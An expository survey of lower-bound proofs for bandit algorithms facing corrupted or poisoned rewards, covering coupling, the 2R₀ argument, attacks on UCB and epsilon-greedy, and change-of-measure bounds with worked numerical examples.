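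Markov's inequality bounds that probability, because under it a non-negative quantity with mean m exceeds C with probability at most m/C. An adversary that would spend C/4 on average therefore runs out of budget in at most a quarter of runs. The inequality needs no assumption about how the learner chooses its actions.

### A lower bound of order dC with noisy rewards

Kim and colleagues use this argument to extend the noiseless d-instance bound from *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* to noisy rewards. They study generalised linear bandits, in which an arm's mean reward is a known increasing function of a weighted sum of its features, with unknown weights. For clicks, the function might be the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability.

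Their construction has d arms, represented by unit vectors placed symmetrically around a common direction. In instance i, the vector of unknown weights points in the same direction as arm i, so arm i is the best and every other arm is worse by the same gap Δ. Narrowing the angle between the arms makes the gap smaller, so any sufficiently small Δ is possible. In an ordinary bandit with rewards of 0 and 1, it is enough to give one arm a success probability of 1/2 + Δ and the others 1/2.

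The proof then goes as follows.

1. Set Δ = dC/(4T), and pick the good arm I uniformly at random from the d arms.
2. Let an unlimited adversary replace every reward from arm I with a fake one. The transcript now has the same distribution for every value of I, so the learner pulls arm I with probability 1/d in each round.
3. Each of those pulls costs Δ on average. Expected spending is T × (1/d) × Δ = C/4, and expected regret is TΔ(1 − 1/d).
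4. Let the real adversary do the same, but check the cost of each replacement first. The first time a replacement would take total spending above C, it reports the true reward and makes no further changes.
5. By Markov's inequality, the unlimited adversary spends more than C with probability at most 1/4. In all other runs the two adversaries, and hence the learner's actions, are identical.
6. Regret in any run is between 0 and TΔ, so stopping lowers expected regret by at most TΔ/4. Expected regret against the real adversary is therefore at least TΔ(1 − 1/d − 1/4).
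7. For d ≥ 2 this is at least TΔ/4 = dC/16. Since it is an average over I, at least one fixed instance has expected regret of dC/16 or more.

The theorem requires T to be at least a constant times dC, so that the gap in step 1 is small enough for the construction. It holds even if the learner knows C. It also holds if the noise level changes from round to round and the learner knows each level in advance, because the adversary can match percentiles at each level and the expected corruption remains Δ.

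Take d = 10, C = 100 and T = 10,000. The gap is 1,000/40,000 = 0.025. Against the unlimited adversary, the learner pulls the good arm 1,000 times on average, so the adversary uses 25 units of corruption on average. The other 9,000 pulls produce a regret of 225. Accounting for runs that exhaust the budget reduces this by at most 62.5, leaving a regret of at least 162.5. The general formula dC/16 gives only 62.5 because its constant must also hold for d = 2.

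In this example, the adversary uses up its budget only if the learner pulls the good arm about 4,000 times. The learner can pull at most two arms that often in 10,000 rounds, and it cannot tell whether the good arm is one of them. To exhaust the budget, it would have to concentrate on a few arms, and these would usually be the wrong ones.

The choice of 1/4 in step 1 is not always the best. If Δ = a·dC/T for some a below 1, the same steps give regret of at least

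a(1 − 1/d − a) · dC.

The best value of a is (1 − 1/d)/2, which is 1/4 for d = 2 and 0.45 for d = 10. In the example, it raises the bound from 162.5 to 202.5. If the budget only had to hold on average over runs and instances, the adversary could use a = 1 without stopping, and regret would be (d − 1)C = 900. Requiring the budget to hold in every run therefore changes the constant but not the rate dC. Kim and colleagues' algorithm matches this rate up to a curvature factor, and it is an open question whether any algorithm can avoid that factor.

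The gap Δ doesn't have to shrink as T grows. If Δ is fixed, the adversary can limit the attack to the first m = dC/(4Δ) rounds. The regret bound is the same because mΔ is still dC/4. In the example, 1,000 rounds are enough with a gap of 0.25.

Unlike the noiseless proof, this version can combine the corruption bound with the classical logarithmic bound on a single instance. In an ordinary bandit with rewards of 0 and 1 and a fixed gap Δ, a consistent algorithm has regret of order d log T/Δ on each of the d instances for large T, even without corruption. On at least one of them, the attack causes regret of order dC. The worst-case regret on that instance is at least the larger of the two, and so at least half their sum. This still doesn't prove that both amounts of regret occur in the same run, because the adversary corrupts nothing in the first case and by up to C in the second.

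### Hiding the best arm from a learner that only has to name it

*Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking* (Zhong, Cheung and Tan, 2021) uses a similar coupling for best-arm identification, where the learner has T test pulls and must then name the best arm. Regret during the tests doesn't count. For example, a drug company might test ten vaccine designs and care only about choosing the best one at the end.

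There are L arms, and the adversary is weak. The proof compares two instances with rewards of 0 and 1:

- In one, arm 1 is the best, with a mean of w₁, and arm 2 is worse by Δ. The adversary thins arm 1 until it looks worse than arm 2 by Δ.
- In the other, arm 1 really is worse than arm 2 by Δ, and there is no corruption.

To lower arm 1's mean by 2Δ, the adversary changes each of its ones to 0 with probability 2Δ/w₁. As a weak adversary, it has to do this in every round, so its expected total corruption is 2ΔT.

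In return, spending no longer depends on the learner. It is a sum of T independent costs, each equal to 1 with probability 2Δ and 0 otherwise. Zhong and colleagues can therefore replace Markov's inequality with a Chernoff bound, which shows that large deviations of such a sum are exponentially unlikely. They give the adversary a budget of

C = 1 + (1 + λ)2ΔT,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the safety margin. The extra 1 is there because the adversary stops once it has less than 1 left. The probability of running out is then at most exp(−2λ²ΔT/3).

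If the budget lasts, the learner sees the same rewards in both instances and names the same arm, which is wrong in at least one of them. The probability of naming the wrong arm is therefore at least

½ [1 − exp(−2λ²ΔT/3)]

in one of the two instances. With T = 10,000 and Δ = 0.025, a margin of λ = 0.1 gives a budget of 551 and a failure probability of at least 0.41. Raising λ to 0.2 increases the budget to 601 and the failure probability to 0.499, close to the most that any argument with two instances can show.

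A Chernoff bound would not work in the same way for the regret proof. A learner that commits to one of ten arms at random has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the good arm. If it does, the adversary in the numerical example would need 250 units of corruption on average, so it would almost certainly exhaust its budget of 100. A longer experiment wouldn't help, because the gap in that proof shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

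Without corruption, good algorithms for best-arm identification have failure probabilities that fall exponentially with T. Zhong and colleagues show that this is impossible when C/T exceeds 2Δ by any fixed margin. Their randomised algorithm keeps the exponential rate when C/T is below about Δ/(8 log₂ L), so the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 16 log₂ L.

The attack needs a much smaller budget against a deterministic algorithm. Sequential halving, a standard method, divides the test pulls into about log₂ L phases. In each phase it pulls every remaining arm equally often on a fixed schedule, then discards the worse half. An adversary that knows the schedule needs to thin arm 1 only when the algorithm pulls it in the first phase, which happens about T/(L log₂ L) times. Zhong and colleagues show that a budget of (1 + λ)2ΔT/(L log₂ L) is enough to make sequential halving fail with probability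 at least 1/2 when T is large. With 32 arms, this is 1/160 of the budget needed to thin arm 1 in every round.

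## Proofs that exploit how rarely a good algorithm tries the worse arm

A learner with low regret seldom pulls an arm that looks bad. Each pull of an arm with gap Δ adds Δ to the regret, so a learner whose regret on clean data is at most R₀ pulls that arm at most R₀/Δ times. A strong adversary can therefore make the best arm look bad for the whole run by faking only those few rewards. This takes a budget proportional to the learner's regret on clean data and causes regret proportional to T.

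### Two instances and a budget of 2R₀

*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* gives the argument for two arms without noise. The gap is 1/8 in both instances, but the best arm differs.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First instance, no corruption | 1/4 | 1/8 | Arm 1 |
| Second instance, with an adversary | 1/4 | 3/8, reported as 1/8 | Arm 2 |

1. In the first instance, each pull of arm 2 costs 1/8. A learner with regret of at most R₀ therefore pulls arm 2 at most 8R₀ times.
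2. In the second instance, the adversary lowers the reward from 3/8 to 1/8 whenever the learner pulls arm 2. This uses 1/4 of a unit of budget per pull.
3. The learner sees the same rewards as in the first instance, so it makes the same pulls. It pulls arm 2 at most 8R₀ times in the whole run, and the adversary needs a budget of at most 8R₀ × 1/4 = 2R₀.
4. The other T − 8R₀ pulls go to arm 1, which is now the worse arm. The regret is at least (T − 8R₀)/8.

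If T = 10,000 and R₀ = 200, the learner pulls arm 2 at most 1,600 times, so a budget of 400 is enough. At least 8,400 pulls go to arm 1, so the regret is at least 1,050. The theorem requires R₀ to be at most T/16 so that at least half of all pulls go to the wrong arm.

The erasure proof with two arms and a budget of 400 gives a regret of only 200, because the adversary runs out of budget and the learner then finds the better arm. In this proof, the learner never pulls arm 2 often enough to exhaust the budget, so the two problems look the same until the end of the run.

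If the learner's guarantee holds only with probability 1 − δ, the conclusion holds with the same probability, because the two transcripts are identical in every run where the learner pulls arm 2 at most 8R₀ times.

The gap of 1/8 is not essential. Suppose arm 2 is worse by Δ in the first instance and better by Δ′ in the second. The adversary must hide a difference of Δ + Δ′ on at most R₀/Δ pulls, so it needs a budget of R₀(1 + Δ′/Δ). The regret is at least Δ′(T − R₀/Δ). With rewards between 0 and 1, T = 10,000 and R₀ = 200, some possible choices are:

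| Δ | Δ′ | Most pulls of arm 2 | Budget | Regret is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1/8 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,050 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 400 | 400 | 4,800 |
| 1/2 | 1/8 | 400 | 250 | 1,200 |

The factor of 2 in the budget therefore comes from making the two gaps equal. A smaller Δ′ brings the budget closer to R₀ but also reduces the regret from each wrong pull.

### Average guarantees and many arms

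Most regret guarantees limit the average over runs, so a learner with low average regret may still pull arm 2 very often in a few runs. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) handles this with Markov's inequality and extends the argument to d arms. The paper studies linear contextual bandits, where the available feature vectors can change from round to round, but its proof keeps them fixed and gives each arm its own feature, so it also applies to an ordinary bandit with d arms.

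In the clean instance, arm 1 gives reward 1/4 and the other d − 1 arms give 1/8. If expected regret is at most R₀, the learner pulls the worse arms at most 8R₀ times on average, so at least one of them is pulled at most 8R₀/(d − 1) times on average. By Markov's inequality, the learner pulls that arm at most 16R₀/(d − 1) times in at least half of all runs. The second instance raises the arm's true reward to 3/8, but the adversary still reports 1/8. This changes the reward by 1/4 on each pull, so a budget of 4R₀/(d − 1) is enough to force linear regret with probability at least 1/2.

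With d = 11, T = 10,000 and R₀ = 200, some arm receives at most 160 pulls on average, and at most 320 in half of all runs. The adversary needs a budget of 80, and the regret in those runs is at least 9,680/8 = 1,210. With two arms, the adversary would need a budget of 800 by the same calculation. Extra arms help the adversary because the learner has to divide a fixed amount of exploration among them.

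However, more arms also make the uncorrupted problem harder. For an ordinary bandit with K arms, the best possible worst-case regret is of order √(KT). An algorithm that achieves it fails at a corruption level of order √(KT)/K = √(T/K), which still falls as K grows. In linear contextual bandits with d features, the best rate is of order d√T. Dividing by d gives a corruption level of order √T, so the number of features does not affect the level at which an optimal algorithm fails.

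Yang and colleagues had earlier proved a slightly weaker result for two arms. If a learner has expected regret of order √T on clean data and isn't told about the attacker, then an attacker with a budget of order T^(1/2 + 2a) can force regret of order T^(1 − a), for any a between 0 and 1/8. They conclude that a robust algorithm must be told that an attacker exists. Their conclusion goes further than the theorem, which covers only learners with regret of order √T on clean data. He and colleagues point out that an algorithm with regret of order T^0.75 on clean data may keep its regret sublinear under corruption, even without being told the budget.

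### The trade-off between exponents

The 2R₀ argument shows why an algorithm that isn't given C needs β ≥ 1/α in a guarantee of order T^α + C^β. Wang and colleagues derive a similar limit for guarantees of the form cT^αC^β, where C ≥ 1. The guarantee at C = 1 also covers clean data, because the adversary may leave its budget unused, so regret on clean data is at most cT^α. A budget of twice that amount is enough to force linear regret. Setting C = 2cT^α in the guarantee gives a bound of order T^(α + αβ), which must be at least of order T, so β ≥ 1/α − 1.

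The last column below gives T^α for T = 10,000. Up to constants, this is the corruption level at which the argument implies linear regret.

| α | Smallest β in T^α + C^β | Smallest β in T^αC^β | Corruption level T^α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 2/3 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 464 |
| 3/4 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1,000 |

For α = 1/2, the proof shows that regret must be linear in T once C reaches the order of √T. C² is the smallest power of C that reaches order T at that level, but the proof does not show that every corruption level C adds C² to the regret. Regret could stay near √T until that point and then rise abruptly. When tuned for corruption up to √T, an algorithm by He and colleagues guarantees regret of about d√T below that level and has only the trivial bound of order T above it. At C = T^0.4, for instance, the guarantee is still about d√T, while C² would be T^0.8.

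The trade-off is worse for algorithms with logarithmic regret. The proof uses the learner's guarantee only on the first problem instance, where the gap is fixed. Standard algorithms have regret of order log T there, so a corruption budget of order log T is enough to force linear regret. If the rewards are noisy, the adversary can use a coupling, which requires the same average corruption per pull. Wang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can guarantee regret of the form polylog(T) + C^β for any fixed β, where polylog(T) is a power of log T. Such guarantees exist against weak adversaries.

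This also limits what a robust algorithm can achieve on easy problems. To keep its regret sublinear for every C up to some constant times √T, an algorithm must have regret of order √T on the first instance, where a standard algorithm's regret is only of order log T.

### Why a learner that knows the budget escapes

These results seem to conflict with the known-budget case, where Wang and colleagues achieve regret of about √(KT) + KC. With K fixed, this is sublinear even when C is much larger than √T.

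There is no conflict because a learner that knows C can behave differently for different values of C, while the proof needs a learner that acts the same way whether the budget is 0 or 2R₀. If the learner is told the budget is 400, its guarantee for a budget of 0 no longer applies. It has to allow for the second instance even when it is in the first, so it pulls arm 2 more often than it would if it knew the rewards were clean.

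Reversing the argument shows how much regret this caution causes. If a deterministic learner knows the budget is 400 and keeps its regret below 1,050 in the second instance, its regret in the first must exceed 200, because otherwise the adversary could fool it for the whole run. With K arms, He and colleagues' version implies that a learner with sublinear expected regret under a budget of C must have expected regret of at least about C(K − 1)/4 in the clean instance. This is the same order, KC, as in the erasure proofs, but here the learner incurs the regret without any corruption.

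The known-budget algorithm of Wang and colleagues widens the confidence interval for an arm's mean by C/N after N pulls, because C units of corruption can shift an average of N rewards by that much. It therefore needs at least on the order of C/Δ pulls to rule out an arm with gap Δ, which adds regret of order C per arm. If the corruption exceeds the level the algorithm assumes, the wider interval no longer protects against it and the regret may be linear.

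The learner can choose a corruption level to guard against without knowing C, if it accepts the extra regret. But it cannot keep regret on clean data at R₀ and also guard against a budget of 2R₀.

The proof requires a strong adversary. Against a randomised learner, a weak adversary would have to lower arm 2's reward in all 10,000 rounds, which takes 2,500 units of corruption rather than 400. Lower bounds for weak adversaries with noisy rewards use change of measure instead.

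### Attacks on named algorithms

The idea of exploiting low regret first appeared in work on attacks. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who wants the learner to pull a chosen target arm in nearly every round. Suppose the attacker knows all the mean rewards. Whenever the learner pulls another arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to put that arm's mean a small margin below the target's, if it isn't already. The target then looks like the best arm, so any learner with regret of order log T pulls the other arms only O(log T) times. The attacker's changes to the rewards therefore also total O(log T).

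Jun and colleagues then design attacks on two popular algorithms, this time assuming the attacker doesn't know the means. The first, ε-greedy, usually pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far but sometimes explores at random. The second, UCB (upper confidence bound), pulls the arm with the highest score, which is the arm's average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. Here the bonus in round t for an arm pulled N times is 3σ√(log t/N), where σ measures the noise.

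*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) improves the attack on UCB. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) gives a single attack for all algorithms with logarithmic regret. The attacker sees the true rewards, uses them to estimate each arm's mean, and lowers each reward from a non-target arm by a cautious estimate of how much that arm's mean exceeds the target's.

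In the table, L is the sum of the leads that better arms have over the target. Costs omit constants and log log T factors.

| Learner | Attack | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, exploring at a rate proportional to 1/t | Jun and colleagues | L log T + σK√(log T) |
| UCB, attacker doesn't know T | Jun and colleagues | (L + σK) log T |
| UCB, attacker knows T | Jun and colleagues | σK√(log T) for large T |
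| UCB, attacker doesn't know T | Zuo | L + σK√(log T) |
| Any algorithm with regret of order log T | Liu and Shroff | (L + σK) log T, for a fixed number of arms |

The attacks on UCB that use total corruption of order √(log T) exploit the formula for the bonus. An attacker that knows T can corrupt one reward per arm so heavily that the bonus never makes up the difference. This requires that reported rewards have no lower limit. With rewards between 0 and 1 and σ = 1/2, the bonus after one pull reaches about 4.6 by round 10,000, so no single reported reward in that range could offset it.

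Zuo also proves lower bounds for two arms with gap Δ. To make the learner pull the better arm in only a small fraction of rounds, an attacker must change the rewards by a total of at least order Δ + σ√(log T) against UCB and Δ log T against ε-greedy. Random exploration makes ε-greedy return to the better arm about log T times, and the attacker has to keep that arm's average reward low throughout.

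An attack on a named algorithm shows only that this algorithm is vulnerable, and a different bonus or a wider confidence interval might stop it. The 2R₀ argument is better evidence that no algorithm of a given kind can be safe, because it covers every algorithm with the stated regret on clean data. Changing the design doesn't help unless it also raises that regret. But a lower bound needs only one bad instance, and it lets the adversary know everything about that instance. The attacks by Jun and colleagues are better evidence of a practical threat, because they work for any target arm and any set of means, and the attacker doesn't need to know the means.

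Liu and Shroff's attack falls between the two, because it applies to a whole class of algorithms and needs no knowledge of the means. The theorem assumes regret of order log T on clean data, so it doesn't cover a learner that accepts higher regret in exchange for robustness, although they describe it as showing that no bandit algorithm is immune. Unlike in the lower-bound proofs, the reported rewards don't follow fixed distributions, because the attacker's estimates change during the run. A regret guarantee for fixed distributions therefore doesn't directly apply, and the proof needs a further step to predict how the learner will behave. An adversary that knows the means avoids this difficulty by making the reports match a clean instance.

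In simulations with two arms and 100,000 rounds, Liu and Shroff's attack made ε-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling (a Bayesian algorithm) pull the worse arm in a large share of rounds. It required much more corruption than the specialised attack by Jun and colleagues against UCB, but only slightly more against ε-greedy.

Algorithms designed for arbitrary reward sequences are vulnerable too. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) gives an attack that makes any such algorithm with sublinear regret choose a target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds, while the total change to the rewards is sublinear in T. These algorithms' regret guarantees apply to the rewards they observe. Under attack, the target arm has the highest observed rewards, so an algorithm can satisfy its guarantee while its regret on the true rewards grows linearly.

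## Change of measure when the instances still differ

A weak adversary uses up budget in every round that it disguises an arm, so it can rarely keep up the disguise for a whole run. Once it stops, the reported rewards differ between the two instances. But the learner sees the difference only if it pulls that arm, and a learner with low regret seldom pulls an arm that has looked bad. It may therefore miss the change for a long time.

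Turning this into a lower bound requires working out how much the learner can find out from a few pulls. Such proofs use a change of measure, which bounds the probability of an event in one instance using its probability in the other.

Change-of-measure proofs can also give lower bounds on regret measured by reported rewards, unlike proofs that make the two instances look identical. The reported rewards still differ between the instances, so a learner that misses the difference incurs regret.

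### The likelihood ratio of two transcripts

Let h be a transcript with actions a_1, …, a_T and reported rewards r_1, …, r_T. In round t the learner picks a_t with some probability π_t(a_t | past), which depends on what it has seen so far. The reported reward then has probability p_t(r_t | a_t) in the first instance and p′_t(r_t | a_t) in the second. (For continuous rewards these are densities.) The probability of the whole transcript in the first instance is the product

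P(h) = Π_t π_t(a_t | past) · p_t(r_t | a_t),

and P′(h) is the same product with p′_t in place of p_t. The learner doesn't know which instance it faces, so π_t is the same function in both. Dividing one product by the other gives the likelihood ratio

P′(h)/P(h) = Π_t p′_t(r_t | a_t) / p_t(r_t | a_t).

The learner's choice probabilities cancel in the likelihood ratio, so any algorithm affects the ratio only through which arms it pulls and when. A round contributes a factor of 1 if the adversary makes the reports match or if the pulled arm is the same in both instances.

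Suppose the instances differ only in arm 1, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/3 in the first and 2/3 in the second, and otherwise gives 0. Each reported 1 from this arm doubles the ratio and each 0 halves it, so after n pulls the ratio is at least 2⁻ⁿ. If A is any event that allows at most n pulls of arm 1, adding up the probabilities of all transcripts in A gives

P′(A) ≥ 2⁻ⁿ · P(A).

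For example, if the learner makes at most four such pulls with probability 1/2 in the first instance, it does so with probability at least 1/16 × 1/2 = 1/32 in the second. For success probabilities of 1/2 − Δ and 1/2 + Δ, the general form is

P′(A) ≥ [(1/2 − Δ)/(1/2 + Δ)]ⁿ · P(A),

and Δ = 1/6 gives the factor of 2.

### Expected pulls times divergence per pull

The factor 2⁻ⁿ applies when every pull gives a 0. Usually some pulls give a 1, and the evidence from the 1s partly cancels the evidence from the 0s. KL divergence accounts for this by averaging the logarithm of P(h)/P′(h) over transcripts from the first instance.

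The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per round. Whenever the learner pulls arm i, the expected value of that round's term is the KL divergence between the arm's two reward distributions, whatever happened before. Adding up the rounds gives

KL(P, P′) = Σ_i E[N_i] · KL(p_i, p′_i),

where E[N_i] is the expected number of pulls of arm i in the first instance. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, prove this one round at a time. They include the learner's private random numbers in the transcript, but these have the same distribution in both instances and so add nothing to the divergence.

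If an arm differs between the two instances only during part of the run, only pulls of that arm during that part add to the divergence. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) gives the identity in this form for a bandit in which one arm temporarily improves.

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the direction matters here. *Bandit Allocational Instability* (2026) writes out both directions for two arms with normal rewards of variance 1. For both, the divergence per pull is half the squared difference in means, but KL(P, P′) depends on the number of pulls in the first instance and KL(P′, P) on the number in the second. If an arm looks bad in the first instance and good in the second, a good learner pulls it rarely in the first and nearly always in the second. The proofs below therefore start from the instance where the learner rarely pulls the arm.

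### How much doubt remains

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, from 1978, converts KL divergence into a statement about errors. For any event A,

P(A) + P′(not A) ≥ ½ · exp(−KL(P, P′)).

If a statistician guesses the second instance when A happens and the first otherwise, the left-hand side is the sum of the two error probabilities, which cannot be zero when the divergence is finite.

*A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) gives a short proof of a slightly stronger version, TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)). Summed over all outcomes, the smaller of the two probabilities gives 1 − TV and the larger gives 1 + TV, so the product of the two sums is 1 − TV². This product is at least (Σ √(P·P′))² by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is at least exp(−KL) by Jensen's inequality. Rearranging 1 − TV² ≥ exp(−KL) gives the bound.

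The better-known alternative is Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2). The table gives the smallest possible sum of the two error probabilities according to each.

| KL divergence | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber, stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 4 | no information | 0.009 |

Pinsker's inequality is better when the divergence is small, but useless once it reaches 2. Canonne illustrates the difference with the problem of telling a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε. Doing this with error probability δ takes on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² tosses, but Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound of only order 1/ε², however small δ is.

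The missing factor matters in bandits because a learner with logarithmic regret must keep its probability of settling on the wrong arm close to 1/T, which requires on the order of log T pulls of the worse arm. Garivier and colleagues derive the classical logarithmic lower bound from this kind of comparison without choosing an event. They show that KL(P, P′) is at least the KL divergence between two coin flips whose probabilities of heads are an arm's expected shares of the pulls in the two instances.

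These inequalities also show why an adversary gains little by leaving a small difference between the instances on every pull. Suppose it has to hide a difference of 0.1 in success probability over 10,000 pulls, which takes 1,000 units of corruption on average. Reporting a success probability of 0.505 instead of 0.5 saves 50 units, but the divergence is then about 0.00005 per pull and 0.5 in total. Pinsker's inequality therefore allows a total variation distance of up to 0.5, which halves the regret that the proof guarantees. Leaving a large difference works only if the learner pulls the arm a few times.

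### A stretch with few exploratory pulls

A learner with logarithmic regret pulls the worse arm on the order of log T times, which is enough to identify the better arm if the arms stay the same. But dividing the run into intervals that each end at three times their starting round also gives on the order of log T intervals, so at least one of them must contain only a constant number of these pulls in expectation, even though it may be thousands of rounds long.

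*An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (Auer and Chiang, 2016) uses this to study whether one algorithm can be optimal both for fixed reward distributions and for rewards that an adversary chooses freely. There are two arms. The first always gives 1/2, and the second gives 0 or 1 with mean 3/8. The adversary finds an interval in which the learner seldom tries the second arm, then raises that arm's mean to 5/8 from the start of the interval until the end of the run.

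*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* gives an earlier proof that divides a run of T rounds into periods of equal length and makes the worst arm the best in one of them. If the learner has regret R without the change, its average regret with a randomly placed change is at least of order T/R, under mild conditions on how often the learner pulls that arm. For the standard UCB algorithm, this lower bound is of order T/log T. The proof measures regret against the best arm in each round, so the learner cannot offset its later loss with an advantage gained before the change.

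Auer and Chiang compare the learner with a single arm over the whole run, so they have to account for the lead a learner gains over the second arm by avoiding it while it is bad. They triple the interval lengths, which makes each interval at least twice as long as everything before it, so the loss during the interval outweighs the earlier gain. If the lengths only doubled, the loss and the gain could cancel.

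This attack would need a very large corruption budget because the altered rewards continue until round T. Lykouris and colleagues instead treat the later, higher rewards as the true ones and the earlier, lower rewards as corrupted. The learner sees the same kind of sequence, but the corruption now ends when the interval begins.

### The attack with a corruption budget

The conditional theorem of Lykouris and colleagues assumes that an algorithm has pseudo-regret of at most c·log(T)/Δ on clean data. For any exponents 0 < a < b < 1 and large enough T, there is then a corruption level C between T^a and T^b at which the algorithm has regret of order C with constant probability. The proof uses a fixed Δ of at most 1/6 and rewards of 0 and 1.

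1. In the first instance, arm 1 has mean 1/2 − Δ and arm 2 has mean 1/2, without corruption. By assumption, the learner pulls arm 1 at most c·log(T)/Δ² times on average.
2. Divide the rounds from T^a to T^b into intervals that triple in length. There are about (b − a)·log(T)/log 3 of them, so in at least one interval, [C, 3C), the expected number of pulls of arm 1 is at most about m = c·log 3/((b − a)Δ²). This number does not depend on T.
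3. In the second instance, arm 1 has a true mean of 1/2 + Δ. The adversary thins its rewards to a mean of 1/2 − Δ until round C and then stops.
4. Let A be the event that the learner pulls arm 1 at most 2m times in the interval. By Markov's inequality, P(A) ≥ 1/2 in the first instance.
5. Before round C, the reported rewards have the same distribution in both instances. After it, only pulls of arm 1 change the likelihood ratio. Hence P′(A) ≥ ½·[(1/2 − Δ)/(1/2 + Δ)]^(2m).
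6. When A happens, the learner plays arm 2 in nearly all of the interval's 2C rounds, although arm 1 now gives Δ more per round.

With Δ = 1/6 and m = 2, step 5 gives the probability of 1/32 from the four-pull example.

The adversary changes one arm's reward by at most 1 in each of about C rounds, so it cannot exceed its budget and does not need a stopping rule like those in the coupling proofs. On average, its changes total only 2ΔC, or C/3 for Δ = 1/6. It follows a fixed plan that doesn't depend on the learner's actions during the run, so randomising does not protect the learner.

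The theorem measures realised regret on reported rewards. Suppose C = 6,000, Δ = 1/6, and the learner plays only arm 2 for the first 18,000 rounds. Its average regret relative to arm 1 is then as follows.

| Rounds | Reported mean of arm 1 | Reported mean of arm 2 | Regret on reported rewards | Regret on true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6,000 | 1/3 | 1/2 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| 6,001 to 18,000 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
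| Total | | | 1,000 | 3,000 |

After round 18,000 arm 1 remains the better arm, so the learner can outperform it only by luck. Lykouris and colleagues show that, with probability close to 1, the learner gains at most log T this way in this last stage. Allowing for random variation in the other two stages, they show that the learner's early advantage is at most 1.1ΔC and arm 1's lead over arm 2 in the interval is at least 1.9ΔC. The regret is therefore at least 0.8ΔC (800 in the example), minus log T and a constant for the few pulls of arm 1.

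Regret on true rewards is three times as large because the learner loses from the start, but for that kind of regret the erasure proof already gives a bound of order C without assuming anything about the algorithm. Change of measure makes a linear bound possible when regret is measured on the reported rewards, as when an advertising platform is paid for fraudulent clicks.

### How likely the learner is to miss the change

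Two expected pulls in the interval is optimistic for the adversary. With Δ = 1/6, the classical lower bound that Garivier and colleagues derive requires any consistent algorithm to pull arm 1 at least about 17.7·log T times in the first instance when T is large. If the learner spreads these pulls evenly over the tripling intervals, each interval gets about 19, and Step 5 then gives a probability of about one in a trillion.

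The KL decomposition gives a much better bound. Each pull of arm 1 contributes a divergence of (log 2)/3, or about 0.23, so 19 pulls contribute about 4.5. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the two error probabilities must then sum to at least 0.0057. To apply this, one replaces A with the looser event that the learner plays arm 1 in less than 1 per cent of the interval. When C is large, this event is almost certain under the first instance, so its probability under the second must be at least about 0.6 per cent. With only two expected pulls, Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound of about one half instead of 1/32.

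Auer and Chiang's calculation falls between the two methods. They use the fact that the number of ones is at least average in about half of the runs. In those runs the ones offset many of the zeros, so with Δ = 1/6 each pull would lower the likelihood by a factor of about 2^(1/3) instead of 2.

The attack succeeds more often against a learner that explores unevenly. Active arm elimination stops pulling arm 1 after discarding it, so late intervals contain almost no pulls of that arm, and the attack succeeds nearly every time. The best defence against this attack is to keep pulling the worse arm at a rate proportional to 1/t, which gives every tripling interval the same number of pulls of that arm.

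The corruption level in the theorem depends on the algorithm, because the adversary must find an interval that this algorithm neglects. Lykouris and colleagues say that the bound also holds for a learner that knows the corruption is either zero or a given C. But the proof picks C after fixing the algorithm, and a learner told C in advance could move many of its exploratory pulls to just after round C, which would force the adversary to stop earlier. If C is a fixed power of T, there is always a neglected interval that begins between C^0.99 and C, so for a learner that knows C, the argument still gives regret of order C^0.99 with constant probability, but not of order C.

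### Large regret in some runs, but not on average

A learner that notices the change immediately plays arm 2 while arm 2 looks better, then switches to arm 1, and so collects more reported reward than it would by always playing either arm. In the example with C = 6,000, its regret is about −1,000. If it misses the change with probability 1/32 and otherwise notices it at once, its average regret is about −940.

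The theorem therefore gives no lower bound on pseudo-regret, so upper bounds of order √C on pseudo-regret do not contradict it. Auer and Chiang's algorithm relies on the same effect. For a fixed number of arms, its pseudo-regret is of order log T on fixed distributions and √(T log T) against an adversary. Its regret is still large in a few runs, but it explores so that negative regret in other runs offsets this.

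Auer and Chiang force large expected regret with an adaptive adversary, which makes the improved arm bad again as soon as the learner has pulled it more than a few times in the chosen interval. A learner that notices the improvement therefore gains almost nothing from it, while one that misses it still incurs large regret. Expected regret against this adversary is at least of order T^α for any α below 1, although the learner's pseudo-regret on fixed distributions is only logarithmic.

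A weak adversary with a budget far below T cannot copy this. It would need to keep arm 1 either good or bad for the rest of the run, depending on what the learner did. Arm 1 has only one true distribution, so one of these options would require corrupting almost every remaining round.

### Regret slightly above logarithmic

The argument still works if the number of pulls in the interval can grow slowly with T. In a second theorem, Lykouris and colleagues assume only that pseudo-regret on clean data is at most of order (log T)^(1+s)/Δ, for some s below 1. There are on the order of log T intervals, so at least one contains at most of order (log T)^s pulls on average. The probability of missing the change is then at least exp(−O((log T)^s)).

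| Regret on clean data | Expected pulls in the chosen interval | Lower bound on the probability of missing the change |
|---|---|---|
| log T | constant | constant |
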